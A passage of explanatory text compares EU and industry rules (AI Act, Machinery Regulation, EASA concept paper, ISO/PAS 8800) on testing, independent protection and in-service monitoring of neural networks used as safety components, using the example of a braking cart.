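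As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to safety components from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay of up to a year, so manufacturers need to check the current text. For cars and aircraft, the Act instead applies its requirements through their existing approval rules, as in EASA's proposed specifications.

### Proof, protection and monitoring

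The documents differ in legal force, but none relies on a single kind of evidence:

| Document | Force | Evidence about the network | Independent protection | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance | Tests across operating conditions, with formal proof as an option | Backup if other evidence is incomplete | Monitoring and recording |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary standard | Tests and analysis against safety requirements | One possible design measure | Planned measures during operation |
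| Machinery Regulation | Law from January 2027 | Outside assessment of some learned safety functions | Limits on task and movement space | Records of safety-related decisions |
| AI Act | Law, in stages | Appropriate robustness, by any suitable method | Backup plans as an option | Logs and monitoring after sale |

A proof about the network is the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to replace. Developers can often use tests instead, or add a protective function that makes the proof less important. They can't replace monitoring in the same way, because a proof completed before release can't show that a sensor has since drifted or a brake has worn.

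The rules also affect where a designer puts the safety function. If the cart's network alone decides when to brake, it is performing a safety function, and the manufacturer may need an outside assessment. The rules are unclear about whether a network with fixed weights is "self-evolving". If a conventional gate can always stop the cart in time, the gate performs the safety function. The manufacturer then has a much better case that the network is not a safety component, provided it can show that the network cannot bypass or disable the gate.
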